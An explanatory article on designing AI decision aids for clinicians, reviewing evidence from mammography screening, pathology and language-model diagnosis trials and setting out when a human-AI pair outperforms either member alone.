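# Designing AI decision aids that strengthen human judgment

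## What is a decision aid, and what counts as strengthening judgment?

An AI decision aid is a computer system that gives a person a model's assessment, evidence or warning about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Radiologists use such aids to look for tumours, judges use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and child protection workers use them to choose which reports to investigate. Research on them comes from medicine, psychology, statistics and computer science, and most of it examines which designs improve people's decisions and which make them worse. Some of the largest studies are of breast screening, and a single mammogram can illustrate most of the terms used in the field.

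### One mammogram and the places an AI can take

A 58-year-old woman with no symptoms attends a routine breast screening. A radiographer takes four X-ray images, two of each breast, and sends them to a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads them. European guidelines call for double reading, which Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, describe as independent readings by two breast radiologists. If the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where further readers decide. Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, describe the same arrangement in Australia. The woman then receives either a normal result or a recall, which is an invitation to return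 for more images and perhaps a biopsy.

An AI can score an examination's risk before any radiologist reads it, and the score can determine who does. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to the cancer news service ecancer, one radiologist read each low-risk mammogram and two read each high-risk one. In a bolder design, no radiologist reads the low-risk examinations. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports a prospective study in which radiologists read only about a third of the examinations; cancer detection rose by 15%, and recalls rose by nearly as much. The score can also be used just to reorder the queue. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review, cites a hospital where reordering cut the average wait for a report on scans that showed a blood clot in the lung from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes.

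The AI can mark the image during the reading. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system in Singapore, FxMammo, which colours suspicious regions and adds a risk score between 0% and 100%.

A decision aid can also give a second opinion after radiologists have made their own judgments. The radiology review describes a screening service in which the AI checked mammograms that two human readers had already cleared, and passed the suspicious ones to an arbitrator. The service found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls.

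The AI can also replace one of the two readers. The radiology news site AuntMinnie reports that the ScreenTrustCAD study in Stockholm compared one radiologist plus AI with two radiologists on the mammograms of 55,581 women. A more cautious variant uses the AI's reading only when it matches the first radiologist's, and sends every disagreement to a second human. In a simulation on more than 280,000 examinations, this removed up to 87% of second human readings.

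The roles affect the radiologist's judgment to very different degrees. Marks on the image change what she sees while she is making up her mind. An AI that acts as the second reader affects only what happens to her reading after she has made it. Software that clears a mammogram without anyone reading it is not a decision aid for that case, because no person makes the decision.

### Measuring a reader

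Researchers measure the accuracy of a reader, human or machine, by its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. Researchers can't calculate either on the day of screening, because they have to follow the women for a year or two and count the interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening.

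*Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* did this for 249,402 screenings in Southern Denmark, which included 2,033 cancers, more than a quarter of them interval cancers. The radiologists who read first flagged about 64% of the cancers and cleared 97.7% of the healthy women. Among 1,000 women, about 8 would have cancer, and the first reader would flag 5 of them. She would also wrongly flag 2.3% of the 992 healthy women, or 23. Of the 28 women she flagged, 5 would have cancer.

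That last proportion, about 18%, is the positive predictive value. If p is the share of women who have cancer, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

More than four in five of the reader's alarms are false, not because she is careless but because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 124 to 1. With that ratio, even a tiny error rate among the healthy produces far more false alarms than a good hit rate among the ill produces correct ones. The ratio also determines how much a change in her accuracy matters when she uses an aid. For every 1,000 women, losing one percentage point of specificity adds about ten false alarms, while gaining one percentage point of sensitivity finds fewer than 0.1 additional cancers.

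The rarity of cancer also makes research expensive, because thousands of ordinary mammograms contain only a few dozen cases. Researchers therefore often run a reader study, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with and without the aid, and the set contains far more disease than a clinic would see. Goh and colleagues gave 17 radiologists the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer, and did not tell them the proportion. The radiologists read everything without the AI over six weeks, waited a month to let their memory of the images fade, and read everything again with it. Accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points among junior trainees and 4.3 points among senior ones, while the consultants' gain of 1.6 points could have been due to chance. All 17 did the unaided reading first, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. Because half the women in this set had cancer, the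 Danish reader's flags would be right more than 96% of the time here, even though her skill would be the same.

Many reader studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on how cases are ranked, so a system can have an excellent AUROC and still attach misleading percentages to its cases. In a calibrated system, the percentages match the outcomes, so about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out positive.

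A model calibrated on one population is often poorly calibrated on another. Suppose a model is calibrated on a set with as many cancers as healthy cases, and gives a mammogram a 70% probability of cancer, or odds of 7 to 3. In a screening population, the starting odds are 8 to 992 instead of 1 to 1. If cancers and healthy breasts look the same in both populations, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7/3 × 8/992, or a probability just under 2%. A radiologist who relied on the 70% would greatly overestimate the risk. Smaller shifts occur in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British screening services ran Google's mammography system at 12 sites, the incoming cases differed enough from the earlier data that the system's threshold for flagging needed resetting.

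### Three standards of success

An aid "strengthens judgment" in the mildest sense if the person with the aid does better than the person alone. This is augmentation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish it from what they call synergy and many others call complementarity, where the person and the AI together do better than the better of the two alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which L stands for loss, a measure of how costly the errors are:

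L(person with AI) < min( L(person alone), L(AI alone) ).

Anything that satisfies this inequality is also augmentation, but augmentation often doesn't satisfy the inequality. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews and identify birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each task. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of the screening literature, summarises a Korean study in which five breast specialists and five general radiologists read 200 mammograms.

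| Task and measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, accuracy | 55% | 73% | 69% | Augmentation only |
| Bird identification, accuracy | 81% | 73% | 90% | Augmentation and complementarity |
| Mammograms, breast specialists, AUROC | 0.813 | 0.915 | 0.884 | Augmentation only |
| Mammograms, general radiologists, AUROC | 0.684 | 0.915 | 0.833 | Augmentation only |

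The hotel-review and bird tasks had the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AIs, but only the bird task reached complementarity. The standard a design meets therefore depends on more than the design itself. The trainees in Goh and colleagues' study followed the mammography pattern. They were more accurate with the AI than without it, but their AUROC with it was below 0.90, while the AI alone reached 0.93.

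Which standard to apply depends on the alternative to the aided specialist. Where the law or the hospital requires a doctor's decision, the alternative is the unaided specialist, and a rise from 0.813 to 0.884 is a real gain for patients. Where the software could lawfully decide by itself, the same row of figures is a reason not to involve the specialist, at least on accuracy, the one dimension the study measured. Other dimensions matter too. A short-staffed screening service might well want a design that halved reading time and left accuracy unchanged, even though it would fail both standards.

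Neither test covers whether the person can still judge well without the aid, which is also part of what people mean by strong judgment. Suppose a radiologist gets 80 cases in 100 right, the software gets 85, and the two together get 90. The pair passes both tests. Two years later the software fails for a day, and the radiologist, out of practice, gets only 74 in 100 right. Researchers call such a decline deskilling, and an experiment that measures performance only with the aid switched on cannot detect it. Testing for unaided judgment can also favour different designs. An AI that comments only after the radiologist has committed to her own reading leaves her with a full day's practice in unaided reading. According to the radiology review, an AI that moves urgent scans to the top of the list deprives a trainee of the chance to look at them without a hint.

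Defining "loss" also means deciding how many false alarms are worth one cancer found. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 difficult cases with and without an early computer-aided detection program. With the program, they identified 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the cancer-free cases instead of 16.9%. If those shifts carried over to ordinary screening, where about 8 women in 1,000 have cancer, there would be nearly 90 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found. Whether the program counts as augmentation depends on how much harm one assigns to an unnecessary recall compared with a missed cancer.

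### Computer-aided detection as a warning

Enthusiasm for a decision aid has already risen and fallen once in mammography. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software scanned mammograms and marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medical devices, approved it for mammography in 1998 after promising results on test sets. Uptake was slow at first. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that CAD was used on under 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer of older Americans, raised its payment for CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

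The early laboratory studies mostly measured whether the software marked cancers on selected images, which doesn't show how radiologists use the marks, especially the false ones. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic estimate, a 20% gain in sensitivity. With that gain, CAD would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to pick out that one mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

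In 2007, the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that links mammogram records to cancer registries, published a large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in ordinary practice. Its researchers followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities adopted CAD during that time, so the researchers could compare their results before and after adoption, and with results at the 36 facilities that never adopted it. At the seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, biopsies rose by about a fifth, and about 31 more of every 1,000 screenings led to a recall. The number of cancers found per 1,000 screenings barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer, too few to distinguish the increase from chance. After adjustment for differences between patients,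 radiologists and facilities, overall accuracy, measured by AUROC, was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without.

Lehman and colleagues addressed two possible objections to the earlier evidence on CAD: that radiologists were still learning to use it, and that they were reading film. They analyzed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read from 2003 to 2009, using CAD for about four-fifths of the mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and both groups found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. The most troubling result comes from the 107 radiologists who worked both ways, which allows a comparison of the same doctors with and without CAD. They caught 89.6% of cancers without it and 83.3% with it. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup, and the software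 may not have caused the difference, since radiologists may have used CAD for harder cases. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of a warning, without enough checking, is a plausible mechanism. In an earlier reader study they cite, radiologists were less likely to act on a visible lesion if the software had not marked it.

Some evidence supported CAD. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, concluded that one reader with CAD could be an alternative to double reading. That is a more demanding comparison than one reader with CAD against one reader without, and randomisation removes the doubt about who got the harder cases. Still, the American registries, which recorded how hundreds of radiologists used the software in routine practice, showed no benefit. By then CAD cost American insurers more than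 $400 million a year. In a commentary on Lehman and colleagues' results, adapted in The Hospitalist as *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, the physician Joshua Fenton argued that Medicare should stop paying for it.

These studies tested older software. Current systems are neural networks that learn from large collections of mammograms, and recent studies of them have had different results. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports on PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women when they had the support. They chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of cases may have differed. In MASAI, which assigned 105,915 women at random, screening with AI found 29% more cancers with no increase in false positives,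 according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

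## Do people with AI decide better than people or AI alone?

The German and Swedish screening studies tested augmentation by comparing radiologists who had AI support with radiologists who didn't. Testing complementarity also requires the AI's own accuracy on the same cases, which many researchers never collect. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that gave results for people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These contained 106 experiments, with participants who included doctors, students and paid online workers, and yielded 370 effect sizes, each a measured difference between a human-AI pair and its baseline.

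### The average pair loses to its better member

The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference to a common unit, Hedges' g:

g = (mean score of people with AI − mean score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores.

A small correction then reduces the raw ratio, which tends to be too large in small samples. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their mean. If it is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.5 means a gain of 5 percentage points. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

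On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working without it. But people with AI did slightly worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Leaving out any one experiment or paper kept this second average between −0.28 and −0.19.

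The average combines two opposite results. When people were more accurate than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the pair fell 0.54 short of it. People were better than the AI at the bird task and worse at the hotel-review task. Simple averaging would predict 77% for the birds and 64% for the reviews. People with the AI reached 90% and 69%, so they were doing something more selective than averaging. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, but the pooled data cannot confirm this.

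The loss also occurred only in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as most users of decision aids do (g = −0.27). Open-ended tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed an estimated gain of 0.19, but this estimate is based on 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero.

### What the average leaves out

Nearly 98% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than sampling noise, so −0.23 is not a reliable forecast for a particular product in a particular clinic.

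The most obvious limit of this evidence is its age. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments predate the leading language models and that many used simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into a few categories. The settings were also artificial. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that the typical participant completed one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The pair's average result against its better member was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the rest. The estimated difference, 0.34, has an interval that just includes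 zero, and no experimenter had assigned feedback at random, so it may reflect something else about those studies. It is still a reasonable lead. The lack of feedback also makes the experiments more like hospital work than they might seem, since a radiologist can wait a year or two to find out whether a cleared mammogram hid a cancer.

Journals and researchers may also prefer positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no sign of this bias in the comparison with the better party, but they did find signs in the comparison with people alone. There, less precise studies tended to report larger gains, a pattern that arises when small studies with disappointing results stay unpublished. They did not correct for this, so the true gain over unaided people is probably somewhat below 0.64. A subtler bias makes the pair look worse than it is. If the person and the AI are about equally good, the pair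 is compared with whichever happened to score higher by luck.

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to support any conclusion. The meta-analysis's findings therefore apply mostly to systems in which the AI advises and the person decides.

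### Pathologists

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue, increasingly on digital scans. An AI can grade the same scans by itself, so researchers can easily compare pathologists alone, AI alone, and pathologists with AI, though not every team does.

Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, reported one of the best results for people working with AI. Fourteen pathologists and trainees graded prostate cancers by the Gleason system, which scores a tumour by the growth pattern of its glands and helps to determine treatment. The researchers measured agreement with a panel of specialists by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On 100 biopsies, the median kappa was 0.799 without the AI and 0.872 with it, while the AI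 alone scored 0.854. On an outside set of 87 biopsies, kappa was 0.733 for pathologists without the AI, 0.748 for the AI alone and 0.786 for pathologists with the AI. In both sets the AI did better than the typical pathologist, and pathologists using the AI did better than either alone, contrary to the general pattern in the meta-analysis.

The panel's lead over the AI was small, however. On 60 further biopsies that the panel graded only with assistance, its kappa was 0.910 and the AI's was 0.905. Nine of the ten pathologists who had scored below the AI unaided improved with its help, but none of the four who had scored above it did. Everyone did the unaided reading at least three months before the assisted one, so practice may have contributed to the gain. Nobody timed the readings, though most of the panel felt that the AI made them faster.

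In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists examine 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without AI, in a randomised order and at least two weeks apart. The pathologists distinguished invasive cancer from everything else with 90.2% accuracy alone and 92.7% with the AI, which scored 89.6% by itself. Here too, people with AI did better than either alone, but the interval for the AI's score ran from 83.5% to 94.8%, and the ranking could easily change with another batch of slides. Despite the higher average, AI assistance did some harm. The assisted pathologists missed a cancer in 35 of 312 readings, and in 19 of those the AI had missed it too. Some of the pathologists had diagnosed the same slides correctly without it.

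Two studies from 2026 concern lymph nodes, which pathologists search for small deposits of cancer to learn whether a tumour has spread. In *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA*, Kalykakis, Tarampoulous and colleagues (2026) had four pathologists read 105 slides, first unaided and then with LYDIA, software from the company DeepPath, which took part in the study. Sensitivity rose from 77.3% to 87.3% and specificity from 89.2% to 92.5%, while the average time per slide fell from 90 to 61 seconds. The team also tested LYDIA alone, but on the full collection of 351 slides from which the 105 came. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, was 89.9% for the pathologists with LYDIA and between 91.5% and 93.8% for LYDIA alone, depending on the type of cancer. This comparison is rough because the slides differed, but at face value, the pathologists benefited greatly from LYDIA and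 were still slightly less accurate than LYDIA alone.

*AI for pathologists* (Vazzano, Challa and colleagues, 2026) found that AI made readers faster but not more accurate. Six readers examined 172 slides, and their accuracy was 93.3% with or without the AI, while their average time fell from 54.7 to 42.1 seconds. The results do not include the AI's accuracy on its own. Vazzano and colleagues conclude that the AI saved time without reducing accuracy. The nearly identical averages are decent evidence for that, but the significance test is not, because with six readers and a correction for three comparisons it cannot reach the usual threshold however large the difference. Readers did best with an antibody stain that makes tumour cells stand out, reaching 97.3% accuracy in 26.2 seconds, although the stain costs money and delays the report.

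Other estimates of the time saved vary. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), average reading time fell from 158 to 133 seconds as balanced accuracy rose from 0.885 to 0.951. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), median reading time fell from 95 to 76 seconds, and agreement among the pathologists rose from a kappa of 0.55 to 0.76. Agreement is weaker evidence of good decisions than accuracy, because readers who all follow the same software will also agree where it is wrong. In a pilot on colorectal cancer, *Region‐Based Segmentation of Lymph Node Metastases in Whole‐Slide Images of Colorectal Cancer*, the two experts saved one and three seconds per scan, which could have been due to chance.

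All of these were reader studies. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) followed live reporting at three English hospital centres. In one phase, at two of the centres, pathologists locked in their own report on each of 386 patients before opening the output of Paige Prostate, a commercial system whose maker employed some of the paper's authors. Disagreements led to a mandatory review of 142 cases, and 21 reports changed as a result. Hospital boards judged that five of the changes could have affected treatment. These results show how often an AI opinion changes a real report, but they are less informative about accuracy. The study calculated the sensitivity and specificity of the AI alone by comparing its output with the final report, which the AI had already influenced.

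### Physicians with language models

In general medicine, early evidence suggested that even a very capable model might barely help physicians. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Singapore mammography researchers, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median diagnostic reasoning scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and times of 519 and 565 seconds per case. Neither difference was significant. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers ran it alone.

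The same group's second trial had a more favorable result for physicians working with AI. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that 92 physicians made treatment decisions on five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case.

Sánchez's October 2026 review still concludes that AI assistance has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but it counts only the 2024 trial as evidence on that question. Newer randomised trials suggest that AI assistance can help. In *From Tool to Teammate*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 clinicians worked with a version of GPT built for collaboration. The clinician and the AI each made an independent diagnosis, and the AI then wrote a synthesis of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion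 first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly higher than either AI-assisted group.

The gain was larger in a trial of kidney disease. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult cases that combined text with other clinical material. Each participant could list up to three diagnoses. The correct one was on the list in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. The control group had no other reference sources, which probably makes the benefit of AI look larger than it is. Still, the 20-point difference between the groups is a safer estimate than the improvement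 within the AI group, whose doctors were right only 25.4% of the time before they saw the suggestion, well below the control group. Perhaps they put less work into a first answer that they knew they could revise.

Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, where doctors took a course on using AI before the test. The doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without.

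In a consultation, doctors have to ask for the relevant facts, which a written case would give them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI aid in conditions closer to a consultation. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by language models, which were instructed to answer questions without volunteering the diagnosis. In randomly selected consultations, a copilot built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions. The correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with the copilot and 62.3% without it, after adjustment for differences between doctors and cases. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the copilot. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the copilot, among its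 authors' affiliations.

Cusacovich and colleagues also measured the AI alone and found no significant difference between it and the doctors it assisted, but the estimate was so imprecise that either could have been much better. The AI also wasn't working entirely alone, because it relied on a conversation that the doctor was steering. In an exploratory analysis, the copilot helped most on the hardest quarter of the cases, where doctors did 43.9 points better with it. On the easiest quarter, they did 7.7 points worse. But the study defined a hard case as one that its own unaided doctors got wrong, so bad luck among those doctors would produce some of that pattern by itself.

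Some recent results are less encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw a model's standard answer to radiology cases scored 5 points higher than those without it, a difference that chance could explain. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects among 46 physicians who answered dermatology questions with a model that was right about 86% of the time on the pool the questions came from.

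The largest study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics of Penda Health, a Kenyan provider. Clinicians with an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. This is evidence of augmentation with real patients, which trials on written or simulated cases can't provide. The study doesn't address complementarity, because it compared two groups of clinicians and didn't test the AI alone.

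### Why "AI helps clinicians" and "the pair loses to the AI" can both be true

"AI helps clinicians" and "the pair loses to the AI" are both true when clinicians with AI score higher than clinicians alone but lower than the AI alone. In the nephrology trial, doctors with AI scored 20.3 points higher than doctors without it and 19.6 points lower than GPT-5.

The fraction (T − H) / (A − H) gives the share of the AI's advantage that reached the final decision:

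| Study | People alone (H) | People with AI (T) | AI alone (A) | Share of the advantage captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh, Gallo and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |
| *From Tool to Teammate*, AI first | 75% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Bulten and colleagues, kappa on 100 biopsies | 0.799 | 0.872 | 0.854 | 133% |

Any share above zero is augmentation, but only a share above 100% is complementarity, which only the Gleason grading study reached among these four. The meta-analysis also found augmentation without complementarity in experiments where the AI was better than people. In those experiments, pairs did better than people alone by 0.74 but worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

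In the nephrology trial, doctors did worse than GPT-5 mainly because they turned down good advice. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Doctors corrected 85 of these after seeing GPT-5's suggestion and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

A better model can therefore increase both the pair's advantage over people alone and its shortfall against the AI alone. Suppose doctors score 40%, the AI scores 60%, and working together closes half the gap, so the pair scores 50%. If a new model scores 80% and the pair still closes half the gap, the pair scores 60%. The benefit to the doctors has doubled from 10 points to 20, and so has the shortfall against the AI. Whether a researcher describes this as progress or failure will depend on whether they compare the pair's score (T) only with the doctors' (H)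 or only with the AI's (A).

The comparison depends on an accurate figure for A, which written cases overstate because someone has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and built the case around a single diagnosis. For this reason, Bentegeac and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-5 could replace the doctors in their trial. They cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies of language models in which the models beat human comparators in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those models are now out of date, so the 33% is probably too low for current ones. A hospital that wants to know whether the software would decide better without its doctors still needs to measure A on its own patients, using only the information the software would have if no doctor were there to collect it.

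## What must hold for the pair to beat its better member?

A hospital that has measured the AI's accuracy on its own patients needs two more numbers to work out whether a doctor's review improves on it. The correction rate, c, is the share of the AI's wrong answers that the doctor puts right. The spoiling rate, w, is the share of the AI's right answers that she replaces with a wrong one. If the AI is right with probability a, the accuracy of the pair is

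a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c.

The first term counts the right answers she leaves alone, and the second counts the wrong answers she fixes. The pair beats the AI if this sum is greater than a, which requires (1 − a)c to be greater than aw. Rearranged, the condition is

c/w > a/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being right, which rise steeply as its accuracy nears 100%. Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of the AI's errors and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the AI gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 27, so the pair gets 913 right. If a new version gets 980 right, she corrects 8 errors and introduces about 29, so the pair gets about 959 right. Her ratio of c to w is 13.3 in both cases, but the ratio she needs to exceed rises from 9 to 49. At these rates, the pair beats the AI alone only if the AI is right less than about 93% of the time.

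Real reviewers' rates would probably shift with the new version, so a hospital can't assume the two rates will stay the same from one version to the next. The new version's remaining errors may be harder to spot, which would lower c, and a doctor who trusts it more will overrule it less often, which would lower both c and w.

### When some errors cost more than others

The condition treats every error as equally bad. If a correction prevents harm worth B on average, and a spoiled answer causes harm worth K, it becomes

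c/w > a/(1 − a) × K/B.

With the 98% AI, the doctor in the example spoils 3.7 answers for every one she corrects. Her review is still worthwhile if the errors she catches are, on average, more than 3.7 times as harmful as the ones she introduces.

In cancer screening the difference in harm can be much larger. Suppose an AI reads 10,000 mammograms, misses 16 cancers and correctly clears 9,400 healthy women. A radiologist finds 4 of the missed cancers but also recalls 188 (2%) of those healthy women. Her changes add 184 errors overall, but they are an improvement for anyone who thinks a missed cancer is more than 47 times as bad as an unnecessary recall.

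The right answer also depends on the costs and benefits of acting. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a choice such as whether to fund an experiment, where success pays 1 and trying costs some fraction of that. The best rule is to go ahead if the probability of success is at least equal to the cost. By the same logic, if a recall does a fiftieth as much harm as finding a cancer does good, a radiologist should recall any woman whose probability of cancer is above 2%. Nearly all the women just above that threshold will be healthy, so recalling them would make the radiologist look worse on a simple count of errors.

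### Errors that do not coincide

A doctor can correct the AI only where she knows, or can work out, something it has got wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give counts from seven sets of clinical data that show how often this happens. The clinicians answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. In one set, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans:

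| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right alone | 958 | 223 | 1,181 |
| Radiologist wrong alone | 284 | 83 | 367 |
| Total | 1,242 | 306 | 1,548 |

The radiologists were right 76.3% of the time and the AI 80.2%. At least one of them was right in 1,465 judgments, or 94.6%. This is the selection ceiling, the score from always picking the right answer when either party gives one. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* proves that no method of choosing between the two answers can exceed it, because sometimes both are wrong. The paper proposes the ceiling as the benchmark for high-stakes work. That seems too strict for a purchasing decision, since no hospital has the alternative of someone who always chooses correctly.

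The pair's maximum accuracy depends on how much its members' errors overlap. If each member is right 80% of the time, the maximum is 80% when they fail on the same cases, 96% when their errors are independent, and 100% when they never fail together. The person and the AI may err on different cases because they have different information or different abilities to use it (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024, *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*).

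*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) shows that a pair can beat its better member even if both members do worse on the same kind of case, provided that their relative strengths differ enough between kinds. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. A doctor gets 85% of the easy cases and 70% of the hard ones right, while the AI gets 95% and 65%. Using the AI for the easy cases and the doctor for the hard ones gives 82.5% accuracy, compared with 80% for the AI alone.

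Comparing the MRI data with another of the seven datasets, on colorectal endoscopy, shows that a high ceiling does not guarantee a good result. The rates below follow from the published counts.

| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| AI alone | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Selection ceiling | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Correction rate, c | 66% | 42% |
| Spoiling rate, w | 20% | 5.5% |
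| c/w | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Ratio needed, a/(1 − a) | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Clinicians with AI | 77.3% | 80.2% |

The radiologists corrected a larger share of the AI's errors than the endoscopists did, and had a higher ceiling on performance, but they lost more by changing a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones. The endoscopists beat both baselines even though they and the AI were both wrong about twice as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. The endoscopists used a real AI product, while the MRI study used a simulated one, so the near-independent errors in the MRI study are weak evidence of how real software fails.

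Campagner and colleagues prove a general version of the condition. They assume that the clinician keeps any answer on which she and the AI agree, so only disagreements matter. The pair then beats both members if and only if she is right more often than wrong when she keeps her own answer, and switching to the AI's answer helps more often than it hurts. The first requirement is the c/w condition in another form, and the second is what it takes to beat the unaided clinician. An extended theorem covers cases where the clinician overturns a shared answer, which sometimes happens in practice. The theorems are close to bookkeeping, since they require outcomes to be known already, but they can be used to identify which kind of disagreement went badly.

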